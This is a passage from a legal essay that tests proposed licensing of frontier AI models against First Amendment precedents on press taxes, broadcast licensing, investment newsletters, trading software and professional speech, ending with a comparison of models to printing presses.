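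A government can also pressure the press by taxing its supplies. The Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) concerned a tax on the ink and paper that publications used. Minnesota taxed no other component of goods for retail sale in this way, and from 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth of ink and paper that a publication used each year. In 1974, the publishers of only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed any tax. The Star Tribune company paid $608,634, about 68% of the total.

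The Court struck down Minnesota's tax because it singled out the press and fell on a few large papers. The state argued that newspapers paid less than they would have under the ordinary sales tax. The Court answered that a state free to treat the press differently could threaten to treat it worse later, and that this threat could suppress criticism as effectively as a censor. General business laws, such as antitrust and minimum-wage laws, can still apply to newspapers.

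A license for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would also fall on a few companies. The government could reply that the Court allows different treatment when some "special characteristic" justifies it, and that the Court applied this exception in the TikTok case. An ability to help build weapons is a much better reason for different treatment than a large circulation, but the rule has to fit that reason. Minnesota defended its exemption partly by arguing that large papers could better afford the tax, and the Court was unpersuaded. If courts treated developers like the press, the revenue tiers in the FRONTIER Act would be harder to defend than a threshold based on what a model can do.

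The opinion also bears on how an AI regulator could fund itself. According to a footnote, flat fees that speakers had to pay before speaking, and that were unrelated to the cost of running a valid regulatory scheme, were a form of prior restraint. An agency that charged developers for licenses would therefore be legally safer if it charged no more than its reviews cost.

### Broadcasters

In 1926, the federal government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began drowning each other out. Congress created a licensing commission the next year, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the networks challenged FCC rules that, among other things, let local stations carry other networks' programs. The Supreme Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that the airwaves cannot hold everyone who wants to broadcast, so the government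 may choose among applicants. But it warned that the case would be very different if the FCC chose applicants based on their political views.

*Red Lion v. FCC* (1969) extended this reasoning to what stations broadcast. A Pennsylvania radio station had aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook free airtime to reply. The Court unanimously upheld the order because frequencies were scarce and listeners' rights mattered more than the broadcaster's.

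The Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers, even though Florida argued that a few owners controlled most of the press. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it refused to treat the internet as a scarce resource.

Scarcity is a poor argument for licensing models. Chips and electricity are in short supply, but one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's, as broadcasts on the same frequency do. The argument that few companies can afford to train a frontier model resembles the one that failed in *Tornillo*. A shortage of electricity might justify rationing grid connections among data centers, but it would not justify deciding which finished models the public may use. *Red Lion*'s concern for listeners also favors developers, because the FCC's order required a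 station to broadcast a second speaker, whereas a ban on release gives the public less to hear.

### Investment newsletters and trading manuals

Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advisory firm and was convicted of crimes including misappropriating a client's money and tampering with evidence. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the firm's registration, but Lowe kept publishing newsletters. The main one recommended particular stocks and had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked a court to stop him from publishing without registration.

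In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with Lowe. Five avoided the constitutional question by reading the law's exemption for genuine financial publications to include his newsletters. Justice White, writing for himself and the other two, thought the law applied to Lowe but that the First Amendment protected him.

White tried to find the point where regulating a profession becomes regulating speech. The state may require a license of someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and uses judgment to suit that client's needs, because that person is practicing a profession, but someone who offers the same advice to any buyer is publishing. White objected that the SEC would suppress Lowe's honest advice along with any fraud, merely because he might cheat later, when the government could instead punish actual fraud.

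In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied White's distinction to publishers of advice on commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wanted them to register as trading advisors. Registration involved fingerprinting, fees and reports, according to the Federalist Society's *The CFTC vs. the First Amendment* (1997).

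One of the publishers, Robert Miner, sold software that analyzed prices the user entered. It did not collect information about the user's savings or tolerance for risk. Two people who entered the same prices and settings got the same output, and each had to interpret it. The court held that Miner and the other publishers were selling ideas, and that making them register was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It noted that the CFTC could refuse to register people it thought had the "potential" to break the rules.

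A chatbot differs from Miner's software because users often tell it about themselves. If someone enters their salary, debts and retirement plans and asks which funds to buy, the advice they get looks much more like a professional's than a newsletter's.

### A program that told people when to trade

The year after *Taucher*, the Second Circuit upheld the same registration requirement for a different trading program in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). *Vartuli* is probably the closest precedent for licensing a program that produces words.

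Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold a trading system called Recurrence for up to $4,500. The first two versions were books and the later ones were software. A customer fed the software live prices for Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures, and it displayed signals to buy or sell. In its advertisements, AVCO told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without disclosing that the figures came from simulated trades. Customers who followed the signals lost a lot of money, while AVCO took in more than $4 million.

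The CFTC sued AVCO and Vartuli for fraud and for failing to register. The fraud claims were easy, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. On registration, much of the Second Circuit's reasoning favored software publishers:

- Requiring registration before someone may engage in protected speech is a prior restraint.
- It makes no difference that the speech is electronic. Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* is protected on a screen as well as on paper.
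- The signals were not advertisements, so the weaker protection for commercial speech did not apply to them.
- The government may punish past fraud, but the risk of future fraud does not by itself justify restricting speech.

The court also doubted that the advice was personal, because AVCO had not studied each customer's needs. It therefore did not base its decision on White's distinction in *Lowe*.

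AVCO lost because it sold the program expecting customers to obey its signals and make no decisions of their own. The court compared the signals to "an audible command to a machine to start or to stop". AVCO meant them to cause a trade "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient", so they served none of the purposes for which the First Amendment protects speech. The court saw no relevant difference between Recurrence and a program that placed the trades itself, since the customer only relayed the computer's signals to the market.

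The court accepted that the signals might be protected speech for customers who treated them as advice to consider, as some doubtless had. It still let the CFTC require registration for selling an automatic trading system. But the trial judge's order would also have stopped AVCO from publishing its program, Recurrence, as, for example, an academic commentary on the markets, so the Second Circuit told the judge to narrow the order to automatic trading systems. AVCO could therefore need to register to sell Recurrence as an automatic trading system, but perhaps not to sell it for another purpose.

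The court added that people often give orders and instructions in ordinary speech, as doctors do to patients and religious leaders do to their followers, and that judges must examine each case carefully before denying such speech protection. A year later, in the DVD case *Corley*, the same court stressed that its decision in *Vartuli* had depended on how the sellers marketed the program and meant people to use it.

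This reasoning does not apply to most conversations with a chatbot. Someone who asks for arguments about a tax proposal has to think about the answer, and AI companies generally tell users to check what their models write. A coding agent that asks permission before each command is closer to Recurrence. A programmer who approves 200 commands in an afternoon without reading them is acting much as AVCO's customers did, especially if the developer advertised that nobody needs to check the commands. If the agent runs the commands itself, there is no longer even a person passing them along.

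The government would have a weak argument if it tried to extend *Vartuli* to weapons instructions by saying that a novice who follows a nerve gas recipe step by step is also acting mechanically. The novice has chosen the goal and learns how to reach it, and the developer has told nobody to obey. Cookbooks would also lose their protection under the government's reading. *Holder* also treated teaching people a specific skill as speech.

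The requirement upheld in *Vartuli* was also lighter than the MONITOR Act's. The CFTC required the seller to register but did not test each version of the software before customers could buy it.

### Therapists and other licensed professionals

The Supreme Court ruled in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that a state's power to license professionals does not leave it free to control what they say at work. California had required clinics that steer pregnant women away from abortion to give clients certain information. Licensed clinics, for example, had to tell them that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. California argued that "professional speech" deserves less protection, but the Court found no good reason to create such a category. It recognized two narrower exceptions, one for required disclosures of uncontroversial facts in commercial speech and one for rules about conduct that burden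 speech only incidentally.

The Supreme Court tested the second exception in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring an identity or changing gender. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. On March 31, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that". The law also favored one viewpoint over another, which courts almost never allow. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

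Chiles already had a counseling license and did not challenge the requirement to have one. The Supreme Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications and not dictated opinions. Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that the ruling could weaken states' power to regulate medical care. A critical commentary on SCOTUSblog raises the question of whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise suicide, though it suggests that such a law might survive strict scrutiny.

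*Chiles* makes it harder for the government to defend a license by calling a chatbot's answers a "capability" or a "product function". NetChoice, a technology trade group, reads the ruling as ending such relabeling in online speech cases. The opinion also describes *Holder* as a strict-scrutiny case, which supports Cole's reading of *Holder* and would raise the standard the government must meet to refuse a license over weapons instructions.

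The Court looked at what Colorado's law did to Chiles, not at whether it mostly regulated conduct when applied to others. A developer could likewise argue that a licensing law, even if valid for agents that break into computers, is invalid as applied to a model that only talks.

### Applying the justifications to AI

| Justification | General-purpose chatbot | Model acting as a doctor or broker | Software agent |
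|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resource | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Personal relationship with a client | Weak: fits only some conversations | Strong | Usually irrelevant |
| Words that work as commands | Weak: users decide what to do with an answer | Strong only if clients are meant to follow automatically | Strong for actions, weak for anything it publishes |
| No dependence on content | Works for security rules, not for rules about answers | Works best for general qualifications | Works for tests of what the agent does |

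The middle column is the hardest to judge. White's test concerned a professional who is "directly acquainted" with a client's circumstances. A developer never meets the client, although its model may have the client's medical history or bank balance. A developer could argue that it only published a tool, like Miner. But patients and investors need protection from incompetent advice, whether it comes from a person or a program, so a court would have good reason to let a state license the service.

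A state could base that license on a competence test, much as it examines doctors, and might refuse a model that regularly misses dangerous drug interactions. After *Chiles*, it would have a much weaker case for refusing a model for favoring one side of a treatment dispute. These two grounds for refusal will not always be easy to tell apart. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* points out that doctors and lawyers have long risked discipline for advice that departs from their profession's conventions, and argues that *Chiles* sharply reduces the power to punish them for it.

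A professional license would also cover only part of what a frontier model does. In a 1945 opinion that White relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a state may forbid people to practice medicine without a license, but may not make it a crime to urge others to follow a school of medical thought. Similarly, a state might stop a company from offering its chatbot as a doctor until the chatbot qualifies. That would not justify keeping the same model from people who want to discuss history, write a letter, or even get a general explanation of a disease.

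*Vartuli* is the government's best authority for licensing agents. The court treated one program differently depending on how AVCO sold it, which supports a license limited to agents. Such a license works only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone can turn a published model into an agent, however the developer marketed it.

### Whether a frontier model is like a press

England licensed presses because of what people might print on them. The same press could produce a prayer book or a call to revolt, and Parliament passed the 1662 Act shortly after a civil war in which pamphlets had helped both sides. Its fear of violence was reasonable, but Blackstone and the American courts later rejected licensing anyway. A developer can therefore argue that danger alone does not distinguish a model from a press.

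Other similarities to press licensing also help the developer. Refusing a press license stopped even harmless uses, as a ban on releasing a model would. Whoever controls the models can influence much of what people read, and a few frontier developers are as easy to pressure as 20 master printers were. In *Lovell*, the Court defined the press to include "every sort of publication which affords a vehicle of information and opinion". A model also writes its own sentences, which arguably makes it a newspaper as well as a press and gives the public more reason to want it free of official control.

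The best reply is that none of the older systems dealt with anything like a frontier model. A press copies what an author has written, so the author knows what the pamphlet says. Other people can read and answer it, and the state can prosecute if it breaks the law. Blackstone's principle assumed that punishment after publication was possible. A model may give weapons instructions to one user in private, without anyone at the company knowing. No opponent can rebut the answer, and rebuttal would not make correct instructions less dangerous.

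Broadcast licenses prevent signal interference, and professional licenses check a person's training and honesty. Neither was designed for a product that can act without a person or whose maker may not know what it can do. On this view, a court should ask whether the license fits the danger Congress has identified instead of looking for the nearest older medium.

Courts have not usually let the government restrict a medium for long just because it was new. The Supreme Court treated films in 1915 as a business outside the protection of free speech, but it reversed itself in 1952. The press is still the better comparison for a model that converses with users, and the differences between the two mainly help explain why a narrow rule against weapons instructions might survive strict scrutiny. The comparison is of little use for a model that acts as an agent on other computers.

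Congress could also restore some of the state's ability to punish misuse afterward, which Blackstone took for granted. It could require companies that offer models through an API to keep records of requests for weapons instructions, and make them liable for careless safeguards. That would weaken the case for licensing those models. It would not work for open-weight models, because users can run them without leaving any record with the developer. Publishing weights is also the kind of release most like giving everyone a press, so the arguments for and against licensing are both strongest for open-weight models.
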